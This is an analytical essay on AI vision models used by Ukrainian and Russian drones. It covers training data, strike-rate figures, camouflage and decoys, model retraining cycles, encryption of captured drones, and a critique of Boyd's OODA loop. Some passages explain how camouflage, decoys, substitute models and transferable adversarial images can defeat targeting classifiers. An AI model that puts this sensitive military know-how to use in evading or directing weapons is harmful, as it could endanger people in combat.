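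A company can collect training images from its own drones' missions or from social media. The makers of the ZIR recognition kit trained its model on open-source data. Strike videos on social media mostly show vehicles that a drone found and hit, so they contain few examples of successful camouflage. For better data, a company can ask the defence ministry for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flying height. It then trains its model inside the ministry's protected system.

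Specialised models are faster to retrain, but each one gets less new data. Suppose the ministry has 200 pictures of a new paint scheme and companies maintain separate models for five cameras at two heights each. If each picture suits only one model, each model gets about 20. Engineers can blur and shrink sharp pictures to imitate a worse camera, but turning a view of a truck's roof into a view of its side is much harder.

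### What the strike figures measure

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, but the study gives no count of missions. It also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be at least sevenfold.

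The success rate without the software also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so for them a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. If the best crews got the new modules first, their skill accounts for some of the apparent gain. "Success" is also a fairly loose term, since the drone should hit a tank somewhere but may miss the weak spot that would destroy it.

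Recognition can account for very little of the rise. In the systems that Bondar describes in most detail, a pilot finds the target and locks the software on to it. The software then tracks the target without needing to classify it. It keeps the drone on course if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link, and it follows a moving vehicle without the two or three seconds of signal delay that a pilot faces.

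The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the basic technique as memorising an image of the target and locking on to it. A drone that memorises a truck at the moment of lock-on can follow it even if the truck's paint scheme was missing from the training data, and bold stripes might even make the truck easier to follow. Such a drone can still lose its target. In a video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Retraining on pictures of armoured vehicles would not necessarily have prevented this, because the drone had already been following the right object.

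Recognition matters once the software has to find the target itself, so evasion becomes a greater threat as the pilot does less. Suppose guidance brings 75 percent of drones to their chosen target. If a pilot always chooses correctly, 75 percent of strikes succeed. If a classifier makes the choice and recognises 70 percent of the trucks it flies over, the success rate falls to about 53 percent. If the Russians then find a disguise that halves recognition, the success rate falls to 26 percent, and most of the gain from guidance is gone.

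### From trials to regular use

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". It generally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances. With small quadcopters, operators struggled to get within range of a target, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which can't be jammed because the pilot's signals travel along a cable.

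This assessment is closer to Bondar's than it appears from the strike figures, since she also wrote that the use of AI was only partial. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, roughly 0.5 percent of the 2 million or so drones it built that year. The two studies differ on range. Bondar gives an average of 1 kilometre for recognising targets in combat, while the manufacturer said the cameras on first-person-view drones couldn't recognise them at 500 metres. Different cameras could explain this gap, as in the example of the three-pixel truck.

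By 2026 vision models were in regular use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, published in June, reports dozens of AI and computer vision systems at the front, including some that guide drones and find hidden equipment. But the ministry still describes vision on every front-line drone as a goal and doesn't say what share of those drones have it.

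The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from August, lists two of the most common uses of models trained on Avengers data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the final stage. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area and finds a target on its own. Only the second depends on recognition for each strike. The ministry's statements show that the technology has spread since 2025, but they don't give numbers for either use, so they don't show how many Russian vehicles face drones that might fail to recognize them after a new coat of paint.

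Russia has also been trying the second approach. In May 2025 its forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that could detect, classify and select targets without an operator approving the strike, in test groups of two to six. The Institute for the Study of War treated this as field testing.

### Five million labelled frames

In August 2026, Ukraine's ministry opened a platform called Avengers Labs to Ukrainian defence companies, with 5 million annotated training frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from Delta, and the ministry keeps adding more. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply the images, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), a report on the agreement that Britain and Ukraine signed on August 24.

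A month later, Britain invited companies to propose uses for the platform. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 will get access. They can train models inside Ukraine's protected system but can't download the data. The Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform that Ukraine built with the American company Palantir, supplies ordinary and thermal images of flying targets, mainly to developers of interceptor drones.

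Five million frames would make only about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. They are valuable for their labels and for the variety of flights they cover. If labelling took 30 seconds a frame, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to label them all.

Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train models on a much larger collection, 500,000 hours of drone video. This footage is probably mostly unlabelled. It contains about 54 billion frames, and a person watching eight hours a day would need 171 years to see them all. Many of the frames must be nearly identical, since a drone circling a field for an hour records it thousands of times.

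Such archives help most with training and testing. A network that has already learned from millions of pictures of Russian vehicles should need fewer examples of a new disguise than one trained on ordinary photographs. Developers can also test an updated network on the old pictures to check whether it has become worse at recognizing what it recognized before. A collection of 5 million pictures could supply 85 test images, the number in the mine-hunting example, for each of hundreds of combinations of vehicle, season and camera.

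Archived video has no examples of a new disguise, so the delay in collecting them depends on how quickly they appear in new video. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 drone video streams that Delta processes each month show a Russian truck, and engineers want 100 separate sightings of a new pattern. If one truck in 200 carries it, they get 50 sightings a month and need two months, but if one in 20 carries it, they need only six days. The Russians can therefore try a pattern on a few trucks without giving the Ukrainians much to train on, but painting the whole fleet would quickly give them enough examples.

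These times assume that somebody notices every striped truck in the video. Delta's software helps analysts decide which live videos to watch, and according to CSIS it gives low priority to flights over fairly empty fields. If the model misses a disguised truck crossing one of those fields, the field looks emptier than it is, and an analyst is less likely to watch. Analysts could catch some of these failures with random checks, as with rejected sonar images.

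The ministry says its system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, but it doesn't say how it counts the ones the system misses. If the count comes from analysts, it leaves out vehicles that fooled both the analysts and the software. Suppose 100 vehicles are present, analysts find 80, and the system finds 56 of those and no others. The ministry would report 70 percent when the true rate was 56 percent. Better camouflage could then make the system less useful without lowering its reported rate, as long as it fooled the analysts too.

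Foreign companies also have to wait for the data. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers, but doesn't say for how long. If the Russians need six weeks to replace a disguise that has stopped working, then by the earlier formula for an opponent that reacts to each fix, a company that gets fresh data and retrains in two weeks has a working model 75 percent of the time. If it has to wait another four weeks for the data, the share drops to 50 percent. The delay does little harm to a model that is learning what tanks look like in snow, because they will look the same next winter.

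One of the first two British projects turns fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the other develops low-power AI chips, according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Neither directly addresses camouflage. A defence source told Janes, the defence publisher that ran the story, that Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets.

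### Camouflage and decoys

The Russian trucks with zebra stripes are the clearest public example of troops trying to evade a vision model. The Ukrainian version of RFE/RL's report, Чаппл's *Камуфляж «зебри»*, quotes the view that a drone is less effective if its database lacks such a pattern. But nobody seems to have published detection rates for striped and plain trucks, so the paint shows only that some Russians thought it was worth trying.

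CSIS gives two different assessments of how well AI handles disguises. In its study's summary, it says the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but in a later chapter it lists both among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Both assessments could be true, but of different disguises. The study gives no test results, and its examples range from inflatable tanks to vehicles hidden in bushes, which cause different errors.

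Ukraine will probably get labelled pictures of decoys much sooner than pictures of camouflaged trucks. When a drone is wasted on a decoy, a second drone watching the strike can often show the mistake at once. But Ukraine may never find out that a drone overlooked a real vehicle because of camouflage.

The waste depends on how many decoys the Russians build as well as on the model. Suppose a classifier reports 80 percent of real tanks and 50 percent of decoys as tanks. With 10 of each in an area, it reports eight tanks and five decoys, so 38 percent of its reports are false. If the Russians put out 40 decoys instead, it reports 20 of them, and 71 percent of its reports are false even though the model is no worse. To bring that figure back to 38 percent, retraining would have to cut the share of decoys it reports from 50 to 12.5 percent while it still reports 80 percent of real tanks.

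Retraining becomes riskier as decoys improve. If a good fake looks the same as a tank on camera, a model trained to reject the fakes will also reject real tanks, as with the mines and the concrete blocks. Another sensor may help more than another round of training. The American company Skydio has sent Ukraine about 1,000 reconnaissance drones, and its X10D measures temperature precisely enough to show whether a vehicle has been running recently. Someone would still have to train and test a model on the thermal images.

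Many decoys are meant to fool people. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russian troops have put mannequins in trenches. A pilot watching a blurred picture could mistake one for a soldier as easily as a classifier could. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that the Russians were listening. An army that already deceives people will keep doing so whether or not the enemy has vision models, so the appearance of decoys doesn't show when Russia began responding to Ukrainian AI.

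The Avengers test models against known disguises, using a separate set of pictures that includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The scores would be the best available evidence of how well the models recognise disguised targets, but they don't appear to be public. Even a good score would apply only to disguises the team had already seen.

Britain is also paying for work on the problem. DASA, a defence innovation office, is seeking a working demonstration before the end of 2027 through its call for proposals, *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2*. In a separate competition for drone vision models, the UK Ministry of Defence will judge suppliers on how their models perform, not on written proposals alone, and wants them to then improve the models with feedback from live exercises. Troops in an exercise could invent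 a disguise after the models were ready, which would test the models more severely than stored pictures can.

### What encryption protects

Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software so that only a device with the right key can use it, which makes a captured drone less useful to the Russians. Bondar doesn't estimate how much this slows copying. Encryption can't give complete protection, because the drone needs the key to run its own model, and a skilled engineer may be able to extract the key from a captured drone.

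The Russians could install a stolen model on their own drones, though a model trained to find Russian tanks would need retraining to find Ukrainian ones. To test disguises against the model, they might only need to switch on the captured drone and point its camera at a disguised truck, without decrypting the software. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, requires a PIN before each mission, so captors without the PIN can't activate its targeting.

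Russian engineers can learn some things about a Ukrainian model even if it is encrypted. Ukrainian engineers often start from open-source vision models, which Russian engineers can also download, and the Russians have as many pictures of their own trucks as they want. A substitute they train might share some of the original's mistakes. The Russians can also see which trucks the drones attack.

Frequent updates add some protection. If extracting a model takes 12 weeks and Ukraine replaces it every four weeks, the extracted copy will be about three versions behind. However, engineers usually build each version from the previous one, so an old copy may still reveal weaknesses that later training has not removed.

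### From a new disguise to a retrained model

No one appears to have published how long either army takes to retrain a vision model after a new camouflage pattern appears. The closest Ukrainian figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, and then updates all the stations remotely. Training and testing presumably take additional time.

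Vision models may take longer to adapt to new camouflage than acoustic models take to adapt to a new drone. A new drone is loud, flies past many microphones and often leaves wreckage, so the Zvook team knows that it exists and when it flew. Nothing similar alerts analysts to a well-disguised truck. But Delta has far more video of trucks than Zvook can have recordings of a new drone, so analysts could collect examples faster once they know what to look for.

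Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* gives an even shorter time for Britain's Project ANVIL: 24 hours to identify new targets and adapt to changing conditions. Dstl is the government laboratory that helped build the system, and its figure is for experimental equipment in search and reconnaissance missions. The project lets soldiers develop vision models themselves, so they can retrain a model near the front without sending data to a distant office and waiting for the result. But if the 24 hours start only once soldiers know what the new target is, the figure excludes the time it takes to notice it.

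Dstl's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial with dozens of replica mines, in which bomb-disposal soldiers rapidly retrained models for new types of mine. The trial had no opponent who could change the mines' shape in response. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* gives the shortest time, 2.2 seconds, but this is how long a system takes to detect Russian hardware and does not show how recently its model was retrained.

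Measuring the real interval would require a dated record of one disguise. The record would show when the first truck appeared in the new paint, when an analyst noticed it, when the engineers had enough pictures to retrain the model, when the new model passed its tests, and when it reached the drones. It would also need the share of drones carrying each version, because a model installed on only a tenth of them would not yet have solved much of the problem. If the record continued until the Russians changed their paint again, it would also show how long they took to adapt.

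Detection rates would have to accompany the dates. The ministry could compare striped and plain trucks in the same weeks, so that it didn't mistake the effect of snow or a new camera for the effect of paint. If stripes cut detection from 70 to 35 percent, about 30 videos of each kind of truck would usually be enough to show the drop, with the same margins of error as in the earlier example of striped trucks and drone strikes. Analysts would have to find the trucks without the model's help, because otherwise the sample would leave out the trucks it missed.

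Ukraine probably has most of this information, since Delta receives the video and the Avengers hold the labels. Ukraine has good reason not to publish the information, because the Russians could learn from the results which paint works and how long they can expect it to last. Ukraine could share the record privately with trusted allies, or release it once both sides had abandoned the pattern.

Russia may be less able to compile such a record. In mid-2025 it had no equivalent of Delta, and its national network for satellite and drone data was only a draft plan. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need a shared system for storing and analysing front-line data to train its drones systematically. Until Russian units pool their video, a developer in Moscow may not learn that Ukrainian troops in one sector have changed their camouflage, even if drone pilots in that sector have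 known for weeks.

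## Does the faster decision cycle win?

A system like Delta would let Russia retrain its vision models sooner, and many officers would expect that alone to give Russia an advantage, because they learned that the side with the faster decision cycle wins. That idea goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who spent much of his retirement giving briefings on why armies win and lose.

### Boyd's loop and the popular version

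Boyd wrote little apart from his slides. The longest set, "Patterns of Conflict", was published two decades after his death in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). The slides start from air combat, where Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that it could make an attacker overshoot. He argued that in any conflict, a force should likewise operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now called the OODA loop. He thought the adversary's picture of the battle would then stop matching events, and the adversary would over- and under-react until it collapsed in confusion.

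The slides recommend lengthening the adversary's time as well as shortening one's own. This is supported by the earlier formula for an opponent that reacts to each fix, in which the share of time a model works depends only on the ratio between the two sides' times.

Boyd did not think speed was enough. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a new edition of a briefing from the 1980s, he warns that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative ends in chaos. He also objects to the Pentagon's habit of responding to its failures with more sensors, computers and communications. He calls orientation "the most important part" of the observe-orient-decide-act loop. Orientation is the picture of the world that people form from their culture, experience and new information, and it shapes what they notice, decide and do. In a sketch from 1995, he labelled each decision a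 hypothesis and each action a test of it.

The popular version of Boyd's theory keeps the four steps and the emphasis on speed. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, writes in the Strategy Bridge article *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that a generation of Western officers learned to go through the steps faster than the adversary. Polk writes in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most US services borrowed the steps simply to describe command and control, and that only the Marine Corps adopted the rest of the theory.

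From there the argument spread to software. In 2015, *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed*, a post on the computer security blog TaoSecurity, criticized vendors for citing Boyd while fixating on speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum applied the argument for speed to weapons, calling for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, similarly concludes that countries with "an accelerated innovation cycle" will be best placed to keep an edge.

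In retraining, a team observes by collecting data, orients by labelling the data and training on it, decides by testing and approving the model, and acts by fielding it. Orientation in Boyd's sense would also include the choice of sensor, the list of categories and the idea of what the enemy is trying to do. Retraining usually changes none of these, so a team could retrain its truck classifier every night without checking whether the enemy still uses trucks.

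Boyd also had a different reason for expecting speed to win. In his account, the slower side's people can no longer keep up with events. A defender who retrains quickly gains by moving last, whether or not the truck crews stay calm as the drones learn to recognize the trucks' new stripes. Boyd's examples, such as the German invasion of France in 1940, are therefore weak evidence about classifiers even if he read them correctly.

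*The Blind Strategist*, a book by the Australian historian Stephen Robinson, argues that Boyd relied on a false history of German warfare. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* calls the book's broader attack "facile and hyperbolic", but accepts that Boyd was no professional historian. Brown, a Marine officer who reviewed the book, thinks that both critics and admirers have sensationalised Boyd's ideas.

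The OODA loop also fits classifier retraining poorly. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, points out that Boyd designed the loop for air combat in symmetrical circumstances. Two fighter pilots go through the same steps in the same few seconds, and each can see the other. A navy retraining a sonar model and an enemy choosing its next mine do different kinds of work, and neither can watch the other.

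Applied to classifiers, the claim that the faster cycle wins needs at least four premises:

1. Each side learns the result of its last move.
2. A faster update is no worse than a slower one.
3. The contest stays on the same feature, such as a paint scheme or a radio frequency.
4. A lead in one round carries over into the next.

### Learning from the last move

When results are missing or misleading, a faster cycle produces mistakes sooner. Luft objects in The Strategy Bridge that with poor information, speed "will only hasten an inappropriate decision or action". Truck crews who can't tell why a drone missed them lack good information, as does a navy that doesn't know which mines it overlooked.

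Suppose a defender is choosing between two models, one of which detects 60 percent of trucks and the other 50 percent, and doesn't know which is which. Each week it can try each model on ten trucks. If it decides after one week, it will pick the better model about 67 percent of the time. If it waits four weeks and has 40 trials of each, it will be right about 82 percent of the time.

The defender can instead choose after the first week, keep its records, and choose again each week using all the evidence so far. By the fourth week it knows as much as a defender that waited, and it has done better than chance in the meantime. Deciding quickly therefore does no harm here as long as the defender keeps its old evidence and the trucks don't change. If the trucks change every four weeks, the defender never gets more than 40 trials. Deciding daily instead of weekly would then add very little, because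 the useful speed of the cycle depends on how fast evidence comes in.

Results can also reach the enemy by unplanned routes. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who studies how armies adapt, writes for the Lowy Institute that the Russians assessed Ukraine's interceptor drones from videos on social media. They then flew their own drones higher, painted them to be harder to spot, and fitted them with equipment to detect and dodge interceptors.

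The dates suggest a slower response than the very quick one Ryan describes. According to Molloy's study, a small Ukrainian drone first brought down a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. That autumn, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian forces noticed Russian drones with radio detectors for automatic evasion. In September 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that most Supercam reconnaissance drones carried receivers that pick up an interceptor's signals. The first detectors therefore took at least half a year to appear, and about 19 months passed before anyone reported them on most Supercams. Interceptors were rare in early 2024, so the Russians may have seen little reason to hurry.

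### When a faster update does harm

Luft cites commanders whose speed hurt them. Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914 was fast but too rigid, and General MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950 drew China into the war. For a classifier, the equivalent might be a damaged model deployed because nobody took the time to test it, or a weekly update so regular that the enemy can plan around it.

These cases count against always moving fast, but not against having the ability to do so. A defender that can field a model in a week can also choose to wait three months. In a constant-sum game, an extra option can never lower the result a player can guarantee, because the player can ignore it. The enemy's secret radar mode, for instance, was worth less against a fast defender than a slow one.

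Armies that can update a classifier quickly may find it hard to hold back. If headquarters measures a unit by how often it updates, the unit will update even when waiting would be better. Keeping engineers and test ranges ready for a quick release also costs money that could buy more sonar images.

Luft recommends varying the tempo, an idea he takes from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A fighter can move slowly until the opponent has adjusted to the rhythm and then strike fast. A defender could release models every month and then field one after two weeks, just before an offensive. This supports flexible timing, which requires a short production time.

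William Lind, an early advocate of Boyd's ideas, wonders in Slightly East of New's *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”* (2025) whether a decision loop so slow that it is hardly perceptible could beat a fast one, and offers Afghanistan as an example. An opponent could try something similar against a classifier by changing its vehicles so gradually that the detection rate falls by one percentage point a week. A monitoring program that compares each week with the one before would flag nothing unusual, although the model would lose 26 points in half a year. Running the comparison more often would make each change look even smaller. Comparing current results with a fixed earlier period would reveal the decline, and the defender could then retrain easily, because retraining handles gradual change best.

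### Fibre-optic drones

Faster updates are of little use if the opponent stops relying on the feature that the defender has learned to exploit. Fibre-optic drones created this problem for Ukraine's jammers. Such a drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. There is no radio link to jam or detect, so retuning the jammer faster makes no difference.

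One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when cable cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, ten kilometres would have cost $20,000, which made the idea impractical. Both armies were then looking to AI to counter jamming. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), Russian engineers turned to cable because automatic targeting was often less reliable than a good pilot and needed more expensive hardware.

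Beskrestnov documented a Russian fibre-optic drone at the front on March 7, 2024, and Molloy writes that the Ukrainians had copied it a week later. In August, Russia began using the drones in large numbers against the Ukrainian troops who had entered its Kursk region. Ukraine took much longer to spread its own version. In March 2025, a year after the first copy, the commander of one of its leading drone regiments said that about one unit in ten was using fibre-optic drones effectively. Good cable came mostly from China, and pilots were still learning to fly with it. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

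Copying the drone took a week, but spreading it through the forces took more than a year. Timing only the first step would have made the two sides look almost level.

Soldiers' accounts suggest the drones had a large effect. A Ukrainian medic who served in Kursk told the Kyiv Independent that supplies had collapsed because fibre-optic drones were watching every route. Soldiers near Toretsk, in eastern Ukraine, said vehicle losses rose sharply after more of the drones arrived, and one said his brigade had lost all its medical evacuation vehicles within a month. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russian drone innovations were probably achieving the effects of air interdiction (attacks on troops and supplies on their way to the front). Neither side had managed this before with aircraft or drones.

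It is hard to say how much of this was due to the cable. Some of Russia's best drone units flew in Kursk and later moved to the Donetsk region, so skill may explain part of the damage. Watling's RUSI study, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), describes Russian forces using the drones together with artillery, rockets and glide bombs. Both armies kept buying the drones despite their drawbacks, which is better evidence of their value.

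The spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives. It also requires a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery, which make the drone slower, clumsier and easier to shoot down. An expert quoted by Forces News says the cable cuts flight time and payload only slightly, and that the drones can fly more than 20 kilometres and stay up for about 20 minutes. These accounts may refer to different cable lengths. Early in 2025, one Ukrainian team mostly used 10-kilometre spools. By January 2026, a typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres.

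The cable also makes the drone harder to fly. In the woods of Kursk, pilots had to slow down to avoid snagging it on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones with shotguns. Used cable glints in the sun and can lead the enemy back to the launch site. In September 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv found that the Russians facing it still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators. That month Russia was also putting cable on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Beskrestnov expected the cable to reduce the drone's range and the size of its warhead. Russia evidently accepted these drawbacks, since in November 2026 NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) quoted him as saying that Russia had stepped up its use of these drones in several areas.

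Jamming doesn't work on drones controlled by cable, so the share of drones on cable limits what faster retuning can achieve. If 20 percent of an army's drones use cable, a perfect jammer that adjusts instantly can stop at most 80 percent of the army's drones. If 70 percent use cable, it can stop at most 30 percent. A jammer that takes a month to retune will stop fewer in either case.

Jammers still matter, because without them the enemy could go back to lighter and cheaper radio drones. Speed still matters too, in a slower contest over which feature to use. Ryan's Lowy Institute article describes how cables defeated jamming, Ukraine developed interceptor drones to hunt the cable-guided drones, and Russia then found ways to evade the interceptors. An army that quickly notices that the feature has changed can gain a lead in this contest. Noticing the change is part of orientation, which the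 popular version of Boyd's loop leaves out.

Drones that steer themselves also avoid the radio link. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, finds that Russian jamming has failed to keep pace with them. With these drones, the contest again depends on cameras and classifiers.

The opponent of a vision model can change the feature too. Watling describes Russian soldiers approaching Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five, holding sheets that hide their body heat, before others follow on motorbikes and buggies. Even a perfect, fully up-to-date tank classifier would detect nothing in such an attack, because it involves no tanks.

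### Whether a lead lasts

A defender might beat one new disguise after another and still be no better prepared for the next. *The Weakness of OODA* (From the Green Notebook, 2021) makes the general objection that many forces win their battles and then lose the war, because tactics don't simply scale up to strategy.

Watling finds that Russia reduced Ukraine's advantage in drones by copying its tactics. Ukraine relied heavily on drones because it was short of soldiers and other weapons, but this dependence also gave Russia a simpler problem to solve. An army that puts all its effort into updating one kind of system lets the enemy concentrate on countering that system.

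Some of the advantage lasts after the opponent adapts. Suppose Russia has 1,000 trucks in a sector and loses 2 percent of them a week while Ukraine's model recognises them, but 1 percent a week while it doesn't. After 26 weeks, Russia has about 591 trucks left in the first case and 770 in the second. That difference remains even if Russia then finds a perfect disguise. Russia could offset it by sending about nine extra trucks a week during those 26 weeks, so the advantage lasts only if Russia can't spare them.

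Experience also carries over, so the people and procedures that produced one retrained model can produce the next, even if the first is obsolete within weeks. The Russian drone units that moved from Kursk to Donetsk already had a season's practice with cables, while most Ukrainian units were still learning. Ryan argues that armies need a culture of learning and close links between units and manufacturers before a war starts, because the shift from peace to war is otherwise too great a shock.

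### Defences that rely less on speed

A defender can reduce the need to retrain faster than the opponent by choosing at random among several models, as in the truck game, so the opponent learns less from its last encounter. Boyd also stresses unpredictability in his slides, and the ship in the bombing game survives by turning at random. The evidence for classifiers is mathematical, and nobody appears to have published a field trial.

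The method works only if the models have different weaknesses. Suppose a defender picks one of four models at random for each flight, and a disguise that fools a model lowers its detection rate from 90 to 30 percent. A disguise that fools only one of the four leaves average detection at 75 percent. If the defender trained all four on mostly the same pictures, a disguise might fool three of them, and the average would be 45 percent. An image altered to fool one neural network often fools others trained for the same task. Four models also need roughly four times as much testing as one.

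Combining sensors makes it harder for the opponent to escape detection by changing one feature. When Russian drones stopped transmitting, radio detectors could no longer detect them, but a camera or microphone still could. According to Watling, the mix of drones, electronic sensors and acoustic sensors makes it difficult for either army to surprise the other.

Suppose an ordinary camera misses 50 percent of disguised trucks and a thermal camera misses 40 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 20 percent. But if every truck hidden from the thermal camera is also hidden from the ordinary one, both miss 40 percent, and the ordinary camera adds nothing. Thick branches or fog can affect both at once. Watling notes that the Russians like to advance in bad weather, which impairs several of Ukraine's sensors at once. Using two cameras can also increase false alarms. If each camera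 wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles and the system reports anything that either one flags, it will wrongly report up to 10 percent of them. Requiring both cameras to agree would reduce false alarms, but if their misses are unrelated, the system would find only 30 percent of the disguised trucks.

Another approach is to rely on features that the opponent can't easily change, so that the contest stays on the same features. A drone can change frequency or give up radio, but it still has to fly to its target. Both armies have therefore covered supply roads with tunnels of netting, and soldiers carry shotguns. Chapple describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that catches and cuts the cables of fibre-optic drones. A classifier might similarly rely on a tank's size or the heat of its engine instead of its colour.

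The obstacle is often only partial. The Kyiv Independent reports videos of Russian drones flying underneath the nets to hit vehicles. A feature may also be hard to change but easy to cover, as when a crew parks a tank in a barn. The price of a change can fall, too. By 2024, some drones were using optical cable instead of radio, which the cable's price in 2022 could have seemed to rule out. An enemy may also accept a serious drawback for a short time if the battle is important enough.

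A defender can also reduce the advantage of an opponent's faster cycle by withholding feedback. The best evidence is Russia's use of social media videos to study interceptors. If Ukraine had withheld the videos, the Russians would have had to learn more from their own losses, though no one knows how much longer that would have taken. Delaying the release of strike videos costs almost nothing compared with building a faster retraining system.

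Ukraine can't hide everything from Russia. A Russian unit knows when its drone has failed to return, and the Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian reconnaissance drone with two extra cameras for spotting interceptors. Secrecy can also slow Ukraine's own learning if it keeps videos from other Ukrainian brigades. One of the people Molloy interviewed said that each unit's lessons must quickly reach the others, because the technology changes every week.
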